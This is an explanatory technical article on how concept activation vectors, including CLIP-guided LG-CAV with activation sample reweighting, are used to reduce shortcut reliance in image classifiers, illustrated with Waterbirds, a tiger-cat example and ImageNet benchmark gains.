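# Correcting spurious correlations in image classifiers by aligning predictions with human-understandable concepts

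## Shortcuts, image classifiers and concept vectors

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled to assign a new picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is part of the object, like a duck's bill, or just tends to appear next to it, like a lake. The labels don't distinguish between these two kinds of pattern. A classifier that relies on the lake does well on ducks pictured near water but fails on a duck on a lawn. Researchers have proposed many ways to fix such classifiers. One family of methods uses concepts, which are properties that a person can name and can accept or reject as evidence for a class. The researcher measures how strongly the trained model's prediction depends on a concept, then changes the model so that it depends more on the right concepts.

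### A dataset with a built-in shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that has this flaw on purpose. They called it Waterbirds. They took photographs from a bird collection annotated by species, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

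| Group | Training images | Test images | A rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | always right |

A model that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the image shows water would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors would be every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

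The background here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training images but is not part of what makes an image belong to the class. The spurious correlation is the statistical link in the training data between the class and that feature. A group consists of the images that share both a class and a shortcut value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) speaks of the two large ones as majority groups and the two small ones as minority groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training images and the model classifies a fraction $\text{Acc}_g$ of that group correctly, then

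$$\text{Acc}_{\text{average}}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_g \text{Acc}_g .$$

The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. It would classify exactly half of the test images correctly. But when Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight the four test accuracies by the group sizes in the skewed training set, which would give the rule 95% on the test set too. With this weighting, the smallest group barely affects the average. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and got everything else right would still average 98.8%.

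Real classifiers do not perform as badly as the background rule, but they show a similar bias. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that had been pretrained on other photographs. The trained model classified all the training images correctly, including those from minority groups. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. What it learned from the minority groups carried over only partly to new images.

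That 60% baseline varies with the length of training and between papers. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same training after one pass through the data, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on their own re-creation of Waterbirds, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports a baseline of 73.2%. The improvement from a repair that reaches 80% therefore depends on the starting point, so each result has to be compared with the baseline in the same paper.

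The problem also occurs outside artificial datasets such as Waterbirds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

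Geirhos and colleagues also explain why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network can solve this task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules pass a test set drawn at random from the same pictures, so only pictures that break the pattern can show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, they found that it had learned position. They admit that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". A person has to decide this because the data do not determine it, and concept-based repairs are a way of passing that judgement on to the model.

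### Where the shortcut sits in the network

The classifiers in question have two parts. The backbone $f$ turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that is typically hundreds or thousands of entries long. The final layer $h$ is linear and turns this vector into one raw score, or logit, per class:

$$h_k(f(x)) = w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k .$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

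An example with two features shows how a classifier's final-layer weights can produce a shortcut. The first feature is +2 for a waterbird's body and −2 for a landbird's, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The landbird logit is fixed at zero, so the classifier predicts "waterbird" when the waterbird logit is positive. The waterbird class has weights (1, 3) and no constant. A waterbird on water then gets a logit of 2 + 3 = 5 and a landbird on land gets −2 − 3 = −5, so both are classified correctly. A waterbird on land gets 2 − 3 = −1 and a landbird on water gets −2 + 3 = 1, so both are misclassified. The body feature alone is enough to classify all four correctly, but the final layer gives too much weight to the background.

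There is good evidence that real networks often resemble this toy model. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a variant of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A model trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned what the birds look like, but the background often outweighed this in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that on Waterbirds the logit for a whole picture is roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the toy model.

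This does not always hold. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the class perfectly and was much easier to learn than the photograph, they could not recover the car-or-truck distinction from the features with high accuracy. A repair that only reweights existing features can do little in such a case.

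### Concept vectors and the TCAV test

In a real network, no single feature is labelled "water". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to find a direction in feature space that represents a concept instead. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a set of random pictures that mostly do not. The network converts both sets into feature vectors, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. This is the concept vector $v_C$, also called a concept activation vector (CAV). The method does not change the network, and it can work with few pictures. For a test on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 images per concept from a search engine.

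Having a direction for stripes does not yet tell anyone whether the model uses stripes to recognise zebras. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, repeat a known warning about probing classifiers, close relatives of the concept vector: a probe may detect a property that the network never relies on for its own predictions. Kim and colleagues therefore added a test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which asks whether a small step along the concept vector raises the class logit. The quantity is a directional derivative,

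$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C ,$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of images of class $k$ for which it is positive. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, they retrain the concept vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network this check threw out a high score for "dotted" as a concept for zebras, while "striped" survived elsewhere.

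To test whether TCAV scores reflect what a network does, Kim and colleagues made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They varied how often the caption was wrong, trained four networks on the different versions, and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. The networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, however often the captions were wrong, while for cucumbers the concept they relied on varied by network. Fifty people also tried to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, using relevance maps, which mark how much each region of a picture contributed to the prediction. They chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

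The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity and ignores its magnitude, which matters a good deal for repair. Because the final layer is linear, the gradient of the logit with respect to the final features is $w_k$ for every image. The sensitivity $w_k\cdot v_C$ is therefore also the same for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers the gradient varies from image to image, and the score can take values in between. In the toy model, with weights (1, 3), the sensitivity is 1 for the bird's body and 3 for water, so both concepts get a perfect score of 1 although water has three times the weight. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitude as well as the sign. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does something similar by measuring the cosine of the angle between the concept vector and the gradient.

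Magnitudes do not help if the concept vector points in the wrong direction. Suppose the analyst illustrates "waterbird body" with waterbirds on water and contrasts them with landbirds on land. In the toy example, these are the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The concept vector is perpendicular to the widest-margin boundary between them, so it points along (2, 1), which is part bird and part water. A model with weights (0, 3) ignores the bird completely, but its sensitivity to this vector is positive, so its TCAV score wrongly indicates that it uses the bird. Fine-tuning such a model to follow the vector more closely could increase its reliance on the water as well as the bird.

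Real concept vectors do pick up correlated features. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an objection by Goyal and colleagues that TCAV can give a high score to a concept the model doesn't use. If vertical bars are always red and horizontal bars always green, colour gets a high score even in a model that has learned to classify by orientation. Goyal and colleagues propose generating the same picture with and without the concept and comparing the model's outputs. This gives more convincing evidence than a derivative, but it requires a way to generate those pictures.

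Collecting example pictures for every concept is laborious. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, a written description can guide the concept vector instead. Such a model places images and text in the same space, so it is possible to compute how well a photograph matches the words "webbed feet".

### Three routes to repair

TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept but does not correct the model. Kim and colleagues met this limit when they examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and for the mildest grade of disease it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise that sign. This is hard to do, and researchers have tried three ways.

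One approach is to strengthen the right concept. In LG-CAV, Huang and colleagues fine-tune the classifier so that each class prediction aligns better with a concept strongly related to that class. In the toy example, raising the weight on the bird's body from 1 to 3 gives a waterbird on land a score of 6 − 3 = 3 and a landbird on water −3, so both are now classified correctly. But the weight on the background is still 3, so a forest vivid enough to push the background feature to −3 would make the classifier label the waterbird a landbird again.

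Suppressing the wrong concept removes that risk in the toy example, because the weights (1, 0) classify all four groups correctly whatever the background. But a person or a method must first identify that concept. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*) search for it automatically in a frozen model, using the model's errors on held-out images with ordinary class labels. They then damp the suspicious directions at prediction time. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 percentage points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where hair colour is the class and gender is the shortcut, the directions they found only partly matched the annotated shortcut.

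The remaining approach retrains the model on better-balanced data without using concepts. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the backbone fixed and fit a new final layer to a small dataset with groups of equal size. Water doesn't predict the label in such a dataset, so the new layer in the toy example gives it no weight. This requires someone to know the shortcut and label the groups, or at least supply data without the correlation. Luo and colleagues try to avoid even this requirement by clustering the training images and generating synthetic ones for the small clusters, though they concede that some rare clusters may reflect harmless variation in pose or lighting.

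## How the correction ties a class to its concept

Huang and colleagues correct a classifier by strengthening each class's tie to the right concept, without anyone having to name the wrong one. They first train a concept vector, which they call a language-guided CAV (LG-CAV), from a written description. They then pair each class with a description and fine-tune the classifier's final layer, giving more weight to training images that show the described concept more strongly. They call this weighting activation sample reweighting (ASR), and in principle it would work with a concept vector from any source.

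### Training a concept vector without labelled images

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Let $t_C(x)$ be the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image $x$ and its vector for the description of concept $C$. This similarity tends to be higher when the description fits the image better.

It would be convenient to take CLIP's vector for "orange stripes" and use it directly in the classifier. This does not work, because the two networks have unrelated feature spaces: the 300th entry of a CLIP vector has nothing to do with the 300th entry of the classifier's. Huang and colleagues therefore use images as a go-between. They pass the same pool $R$ of about 1,000 pictures, the probe images, through both networks. The activation value of a concept vector $v_C$ on an image is the cosine similarity

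$$a_C(x)=\frac{v_C\cdot f(x)}{\lVert v_C\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

and training adjusts $v_C$ until its activation values on the probe images come as close as possible to CLIP's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\bigl(a_C(x)-t_C(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Both networks stay fixed and only $v_C$ changes. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors, which differs a lot between models. Each probe image also contributes a graded score, whereas Kim and colleagues' method only uses whether an image is an example of the concept.

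Half of the probe images are those that fit the description best according to CLIP, and the other half are those that fit it worst. Vectors trained on these images were better than vectors trained on randomly selected ones. Adding more probe images helped up to a certain number, after which it made no difference. For the correction, the probe images come from the dataset the classifier was built for.

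Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had already found a cheaper link between a classifier and CLIP. They fit a single linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image features, $f(x)\mapsto W^{\top}f(x)+b$, by least squares on the training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Once they have this map, they can compare any text with any image at no further training cost. If $u$ is CLIP's vector for a text, then

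$$\bigl(W^{\top}f(x)\bigr)\cdot u=f(x)\cdot(Wu),$$

so apart from the constant $b$ and the lengths of the vectors, $Wu$ acts as a concept vector in the classifier's own space. All concepts share the one matrix $W$.

Huang and colleagues fit each vector separately and argue that this produces better vectors. In their test on a ResNet-18, a small image network, their full method separated pictures with a concept from pictures without it 77.45% of the time, compared with 70.04% for the shared map. The comparison is a little uneven because their method also learned from 20 labelled pictures per concept, while a shared map needs none.

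### Why CLIP's values need rescaling

The loss above has a flaw that made the first version of the method worse than Kim and colleagues' original. CLIP's image-text similarities have a different average and spread from the classifier's activation values. Suppose CLIP's values for a concept average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the classifier's activations typically average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A concept vector that ranked all the probe images correctly, but at the classifier's usual level, would be off by about 0.30 on each image. That is a squared error of 0.09 per image, a hundred times the variance of CLIP's values (0.03² = 0.0009). Training would then mostly adjust the level, and the differences between images, which carry the information about the concept, would hardly matter.

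Huang and colleagues correct this with a step they call Gaussian alignment. It replaces each CLIP value by

$$\tilde t_C(x)=\frac{t_C(x)-\mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\cdot\sigma_{\text{target}}+\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in each model. In the example, an image with a CLIP value of 0.26 lies two standard deviations above the average, so its new value is 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. The order of the images stays the same.

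There is no trained concept vector yet with which to measure the mean and spread for the classifier, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for every pair of probe images. This assumes that a concept vector will lie about as close to the images as the images lie to each other. The assumption is rough, but it worked. On the ResNet-18, the original concept vectors had an accuracy of 68.92%, while the new ones reached only 67.23% without the alignment and 74.89% with it. The three ranked in the same order on all nine networks tested.

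The paper includes a proof that the formula turns one Gaussian distribution into the other. The formula would match the mean and spread of distributions of any shape, so the Gaussian assumption matters only for matching the whole distributions. Huang and colleagues observed that the values look roughly Gaussian. One might expect two peaks, since the probe images come from the two ends of CLIP's ranking, but a linear rescaling would still match the mean and spread.

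### Better descriptions and steadier probe images

Two further modules improve the vector. CLIP's vector for a text depends on the exact phrasing, so in the concept ensemble module Huang and colleagues insert the concept into 29 templates, such as "a bright photo of the {}" and "a sketch of the {}", and average the resulting text vectors. Moayeri and colleagues average over templates in the same way. The templates come from CLIP's original use, recognising whole objects, and some are odd for a description of parts ("the origami {}"). Averaging still raised concept accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 74.89% to 76.41%.

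The other module, deviation sample reweighting, gives some probe images more influence than others. It needs a few pictures that are known to show the concept, ten in the tests. For each probe image, Huang and colleagues compute its cosine similarity to each of these pictures in the classifier's feature space, and then the standard deviation $s(x)$ of these similarities. The weight of the probe image is

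$$\omega(x)=|R|\cdot\frac{\exp(-s(x))}{\sum_{x'\in R}\exp(-s(x'))}.$$

The factor $|R|$ makes the weights average 1. An image that closely resembles three of the ten pictures but hardly resembles the other seven has a large $s(x)$ and counts for less, because its resemblance probably comes from something other than the concept. An image that is equally unlike all ten has a small $s(x)$ and counts for more, which makes sense if it is meant as a clear counterexample. This module brought the accuracy to the 77.45% mentioned above.

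Huang and colleagues have no labelled pictures of the concepts when they correct the model, so they leave out both deviation sample reweighting and the ordinary classification loss they added in the accuracy tests. They train the correction vectors only on CLIP's rescaled values. The 77.45% figure therefore comes from vectors trained with more supervision than the ones used for correction.

Huang and colleagues check the vectors without this supervision separately. They use CLIP to pick the 50 test images that best fit a description, then count how many of them are among the 100 images with the highest activation values. The share was between 73% and 86% depending on the network, against about 5% for a random vector. The vectors therefore capture what CLIP associates with a description, but this check can't show whether those associations are right, because CLIP also supplies the correct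 answers.

Concept vectors tend to point in similar directions when their concepts occur in the same places. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the cosine similarity is 0.535 between the ordinary concept vectors for "toilet" and "countertop", and 0.448 between those for "bush" and "river".

### Choosing a concept for each class

Correcting a classifier with 1,000 classes requires choosing 1,000 concepts. Huang and colleagues choose concepts in one of two ways, depending on the number of classes.

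For a random selection of 40 ImageNet classes they wrote the descriptions by hand, using Wikipedia. Some examples:

| Class | Description |
|---|---|
| Electric ray | A round marine animal with a stocky tail |
| Otterhound | A dog animal with dense shaggy coat and webbed feet |
| Golden retriever | A dog animal with long tails and dark eyes |
| Gong | A flat, circular metal disc |
| Bath towel | A rectangular, thin object made of fabric |
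| Doormat | A rectangular piece of fabric material |

A person can read these concepts and judge whether they are evidence for the class. Almost all of them describe the object and leave out its surroundings. The entry for the electric ray doesn't include the sea floor, and the one for the gazelle doesn't include the savanna, which is desirable in a correction for shortcuts.

The concepts are worse at telling classes apart. Many dogs have long tails and dark eyes, and the descriptions of a bath towel and a doormat are nearly interchangeable. This matters less because the correction only uses a concept to rank images within its own class, so the golden retriever vector doesn't need to separate golden retrievers from other dogs.

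Writing such descriptions for hundreds of classes is too much work, so for large datasets Huang and colleagues use a template. For each class $k$, they find the class $k'$ that the original model most often mistakes it for. The description is "a photo of class k, not k'", for instance "a photo of tiger cat, not tabby cat". The idea comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained some concept vectors to contrast one concept with another instead of with random pictures. Huang and colleagues use the template for all of ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and CUB-200-2011 (bird photographs labelled by species).

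The formula makes the method practical but gives up much of its appeal, because "tiger cat, not tabby cat" names no property that a person could accept or reject as evidence. It only repeats the class name and leaves CLIP to fill in what a tiger cat looks like. If CLIP links a bird species with water, a vector trained on the name of that species may well include the water. It is also unclear how CLIP handles the word "not". If the text encoder largely ignores it, the description refers to both classes, and the concept vector may point towards features that they share. Huang and colleagues do not test this separately.

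### Weighting the training images

With a concept vector for each class, the correction can begin. Let $I_k$ be the set of training images of class $k$, and $v_C$ the vector of the concept that belongs to this class. Huang and colleagues compute the activation value of every image in $I_k$ and turn these values into weights with a softmax:

$$\omega(x)=|I_k|\cdot\frac{\exp\bigl(a_C(x)\bigr)}{\sum_{x'\in I_k}\exp\bigl(a_C(x')\bigr)} .$$

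Suppose that a class has only three training images, with activation values of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. The exponentials add up to 4.714, so the weights are as follows:

| Activation value | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.117 | 3 × 2.117 / 4.714 = 1.35 |
| 0.40 | 1.492 | 3 × 1.492 / 4.714 = 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 1.105 | 3 × 1.105 / 4.714 = 0.70 |

The weights add up to 3, the number of images. The same rule holds for every class, so each class keeps its total weight relative to the others. The weights only shift influence between images of the same class, and even the image that shows the least of the concept keeps some of its influence. How much influence shifts depends on how far apart the activation values are. In the paper's illustration for a cat with orange stripes, strongly activated images have values of 0.72 to 0.76 and weakly activated ones about 0.44, so real weights can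 lie closer together than those in the table.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tune the classifier with its usual loss, in which each image now counts according to its weight. They freeze the backbone and train only the final layer, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. This takes little compute because each image's feature vector and activation value stay fixed when the backbone is frozen, so the weights only have to be computed once.

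### What the weights do to the final layer

The concept vector $v_C$ enters the fine-tuning loss only through the weights, and no term in the loss measures how closely the class weights $w_k$ line up with $v_C$. The gradient shows how the class still comes to depend more on the concept.

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $k$, which is the softmax of its logits. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and weights $\omega_i$, the weighted cross-entropy is

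$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\log p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

and its gradient with respect to the weights of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k}=-\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\omega_i\bigl(1-p_k(x_i)\bigr)f(x_i)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq k}\omega_i\,p_k(x_i)\,f(x_i).$$

Gradient descent moves $w_k$ against the gradient, so each image of class $k$ adds a multiple of its feature vector to $w_k$, and each image of another class subtracts a multiple of its feature vector. For an image of class $k$, the multiple is the product of the concept weight $\omega_i$ and the remaining error $1-p_k(x_i)$. An image that the model already confidently assigns to class $k$ therefore adds very little, however strongly it shows the concept.

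The three images from the table can show the effect. Suppose the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 for the right class. Suppose also that their feature vectors have length 1 and only two components, one along the concept vector and one for everything else in the picture. The activation value is then simply the first component, and the vectors are (0.75, 0.66), (0.40, 0.92) and (0.10, 0.99). Apart from the constant factor of learning rate over $N$, these images change $w_k$ by

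$$\text{equal weights:}\quad 0.5\,f(x_1)+0.5\,f(x_2)+0.5\,f(x_3)\approx(0.63,\;1.29),$$

$$\text{ASR:}\quad 0.67\,f(x_1)+0.47\,f(x_2)+0.35\,f(x_3)\approx(0.73,\;1.23).$$

The step along the concept grows by 17%, and the step along everything else shrinks by 4%. An image's logit rises by the product of this step and the image's feature vector. The first image shows the concept most clearly, and the third barely shows it. With equal weights, their logits rise by 1.32 and 1.34. With ASR, they rise by 1.36 and 1.30, so the image that shows the concept more clearly now gains more. The same holds for new images with similar features.

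The correction ties a class to its concept only indirectly, because it moves $w_k$ towards the whole feature vectors of the highly activated images, including anything else those images have in common. If the clearest pictures of a waterbird's bill also show the most water, the step moves $w_k$ towards the features of water too. Whether the correction weakens a shortcut therefore depends on how the concept and the shortcut occur together in the training images.

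Images of other classes are weighted using the concepts of those classes. When the model learns to separate tiger cats from tabby cats, the tabbies that best match the tabby description push the classifier's tiger cat weights away most strongly, other things being equal. This second effect could matter as much as the first for classes that the model often confuses.

### Why not align the class with the concept directly?

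An alternative is to add a loss term that rewards a high cosine similarity between $v_C$ and $w_k$, the gradient of the class logit. An earlier method, Concept Distillation, similarly aligns gradients with concept vectors. Huang and colleagues rejected this approach for large datasets because it "would easily interfere with other correct concepts" on which the class depends.

The mathematics bears them out. If $\hat w_k$ and $\hat v_C$ are the two vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine rises fastest in the direction

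$$\frac{\partial\cos(w_k,v_C)}{\partial w_k}=\frac{1}{\lVert w_k\rVert}\Bigl(\hat v_C-\cos(w_k,v_C)\,\hat w_k\Bigr).$$

The second term subtracts part of $w_k$, and so part of the weight on every feature the class currently relies on. Suppose the tiger cat class has a weight of 2 on stripes and a weight of 2 on a cat's face, and the concept vector stands for stripes alone. The cosine is 0.71, and the bracket is (1, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, −0.5). A step in this direction lowers the weight on the face by as much as it raises the weight on stripes. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the face has no weight left, at which point a striped cushion scores as high as a striped cat. This calculation doesn't use the training images, so it lowers the weight on the face even if the face is useful for classifying them.

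ASR avoids this because it keeps the ordinary classification loss. If the cat's face helps to predict the label, using it still lowers the loss on the weighted images. The classifier can also keep using a shortcut, such as water, that helps to predict the label in those images.

Huang and colleagues tried direct alignment with their own concept vectors on ImageNet, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of all nine networks. They report one result per network and do not show how accuracy changes with the strength of the alignment term. A weaker term might have lowered accuracy less, so their result is stronger evidence against their version of direct alignment than against direct alignment in general.

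ASR seems to have had no direct successors, but one later method also turns concept scores into weights for training images. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) presents this method, CBDebug, for concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. An expert marks the concepts the model should not use. CBDebug uses the model's own scores to estimate how strongly each training image shows these concepts, and chooses weights that make them statistically independent of the label. It also augments images that follow the shortcut, and then fine-tunes the model on the weighted data.

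The Waterbirds counts show how different such weights are from those of ASR. To make background $a$ independent of class $y$, an image needs the weight $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$. If the scores identified the background perfectly, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of

$$\frac{1113\times3554}{4795\times56}\approx14.7,$$

because 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds and 3,554 show land. Each waterbird on water would get about 0.27. These weights act on the spurious correlation itself, whereas those of ASR depend on the wanted concept alone. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), a method for vision transformers, does not leave the guidance to image weights: its loss has separate terms for what belongs to a concept and what does not.

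### The tiger cat

Huang and colleagues illustrate their correction with a photograph of a tiger cat that a ResNet-18 misclassified as a tabby cat. The concept for the tiger cat class was "a cat animal with orange stripes", and the photograph's activation value for it was 0.7488, close to the highest values they show. Before the correction, the model gave the photograph a score of 0.0947 for "tiger cat" and 0.1762 for "tabby cat". Afterwards the scores were 0.1662 and 0.1490, so the model classified it correctly. A relevance map for the tiger cat prediction also concentrated more on the cat's body than before.

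This is what we would expect from the gradient. Training images with clear orange stripes had more influence on the tiger cat weights, and an image with similar features gained a higher logit. But one image illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it, and the authors selected both this image and the eight other corrections in their appendix. They also do not show what the model would have predicted after the same 20 epochs with equal weights. Any fine-tuning changes the final layer, and a small change can reverse the order of two classes that score this close together.

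The original mistake may not have involved a shortcut. Tiger cats and tabby cats look alike, and a model can confuse them even if it uses only features of the cat. To show that a shortcut was involved, one would have to identify what in the photograph favoured "tabby cat", such as a sofa or a windowsill, then change it and see whether the corrected model's prediction shifts less than the original's.

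## Results on ordinary accuracy benchmarks

To test whether the correction works in general, and not just on one photograph of a tiger cat, Huang and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy before and after the correction on four image datasets: all of ImageNet, 40 of its classes, CUB-200-2011 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose in all 28 comparisons, though always by less than one percentage point.

### The gains on ImageNet

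The ImageNet test covers seven convolutional networks (ResNet, DenseNet and VGG) and two vision transformers (ViT), all pretrained by others. Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning four times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent before the correction, after it, and with knowledge distillation, the closest competing method.

| Network | Original | Knowledge distillation | ASR | Gain from ASR | Lead over distillation |
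|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 69.93 | 70.26 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.31 | 73.49 | 73.66 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 76.27 | 76.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43 | 74.68 | 74.94 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.60 | 75.99 | 76.28 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| VGG-13 | 69.93 | 70.06 | 70.19 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| VGG-19 | 72.38 | 72.46 | 72.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B | 81.07 | 81.15 | 81.38 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
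| ViT-L | 79.67 | 79.77 | 80.05 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Accuracy rises by an average of 0.39 percentage points. On ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 pictures, the corrected networks classify between 110 and 340 more pictures correctly.

Luck is unlikely to explain these gains. For the four networks where Huang and colleagues report the spread, the standard deviation between runs is only 0.02 to 0.04 points. That spread doesn't include the luck of which pictures are in the test set, but with 50,000 pictures this matters little. If the correction fixes $b$ answers and spoils $c$, the net gain is $b-c$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. If $b+c$ were 1,000, the standard error would be about 32 pictures, less than a third of the smallest gain, which is 110 pictures.

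Huang and colleagues do not say which pictures they used to find the frequently confused class named in each template description. If they used the test pictures, some information about the test leaked into the correction and could have given the method an unfair advantage. The effect would probably be small, since most classes would be confused with the same class in the training pictures.

### The smaller datasets

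| Dataset | Networks | Concept descriptions | Gain in points | Gain in test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 9 | template | 0.22 to 0.68 | 110 to 340 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet, 40 classes | 9 | written by hand | 0.39 to 0.91 | 8 to 18 of 2,000 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 5 | template | 0.32 to 0.64 | 19 to 37 of 5,794 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | template | 0.25 to 0.51 | 25 to 51 of 10,000 |

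The 40-class test is the only one of the four in which a person wrote the concepts. Its largest gain is for DenseNet-121, from 92.00% to 92.91%. With 50 test pictures per class, that is about 18 pictures out of 2,000. (The original accuracies are all multiples of 0.05, as they should be if each picture is worth 0.05 points.)

With only 2,000 pictures, chance is harder to rule out. If the correction fixed 40 answers and spoiled 22, the net gain would be 18 pictures, with a standard error of about 8, so the gain would be a little over two standard errors. ViT-B's gain of 8 pictures could easily be chance. All nine networks improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they were all tested on the same pictures, so it is weaker evidence than nine separate tests would be.

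The statistical evidence is therefore strongest for the template descriptions, which name no property that a person could check. The evidence for the readable, hand-written concepts depends on a few pictures per network.

The tiger cat example fits neither ImageNet test. It uses a readable concept, orange stripes, but the photograph's wrong label was "tabby cat", which is not one of the 40 classes. The example seems to come from a setup that combines hand-written concepts with a larger set of classes, for which Huang and colleagues report no overall accuracy.

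### How fair the comparisons are

Knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate the class probabilities of another, in this case CLIP. This is the fairest comparison, because Huang and colleagues again froze the backbone and trained only the final layer, and both methods draw on CLIP. Distillation raised accuracy by 0.17 points on average, more than two fifths of the gain from ASR, without using any concept vectors. It might have done better with other settings. Huang and colleagues don't report how much weight the distillation gave to CLIP's predictions relative to the true labels.

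Concept Distillation, which directly aligns classes with their concepts, lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 0.39 points. The comparison is fair in that it uses the same concept vectors, but Huang and colleagues applied the method to a much larger dataset than it was designed for.

Label-free CBM is a concept bottleneck model that uses CLIP instead of people to annotate the concepts. With a ResNet-50, it reaches 71.95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.47% for ASR. The two results are not directly comparable, because bottleneck models typically trade accuracy for interpretability, as *Concept activation vectors* (2025) notes. The uncorrected ResNet-50 scores 76.13%, so ASR's correction accounts for 0.34 of the 4.52-point difference.

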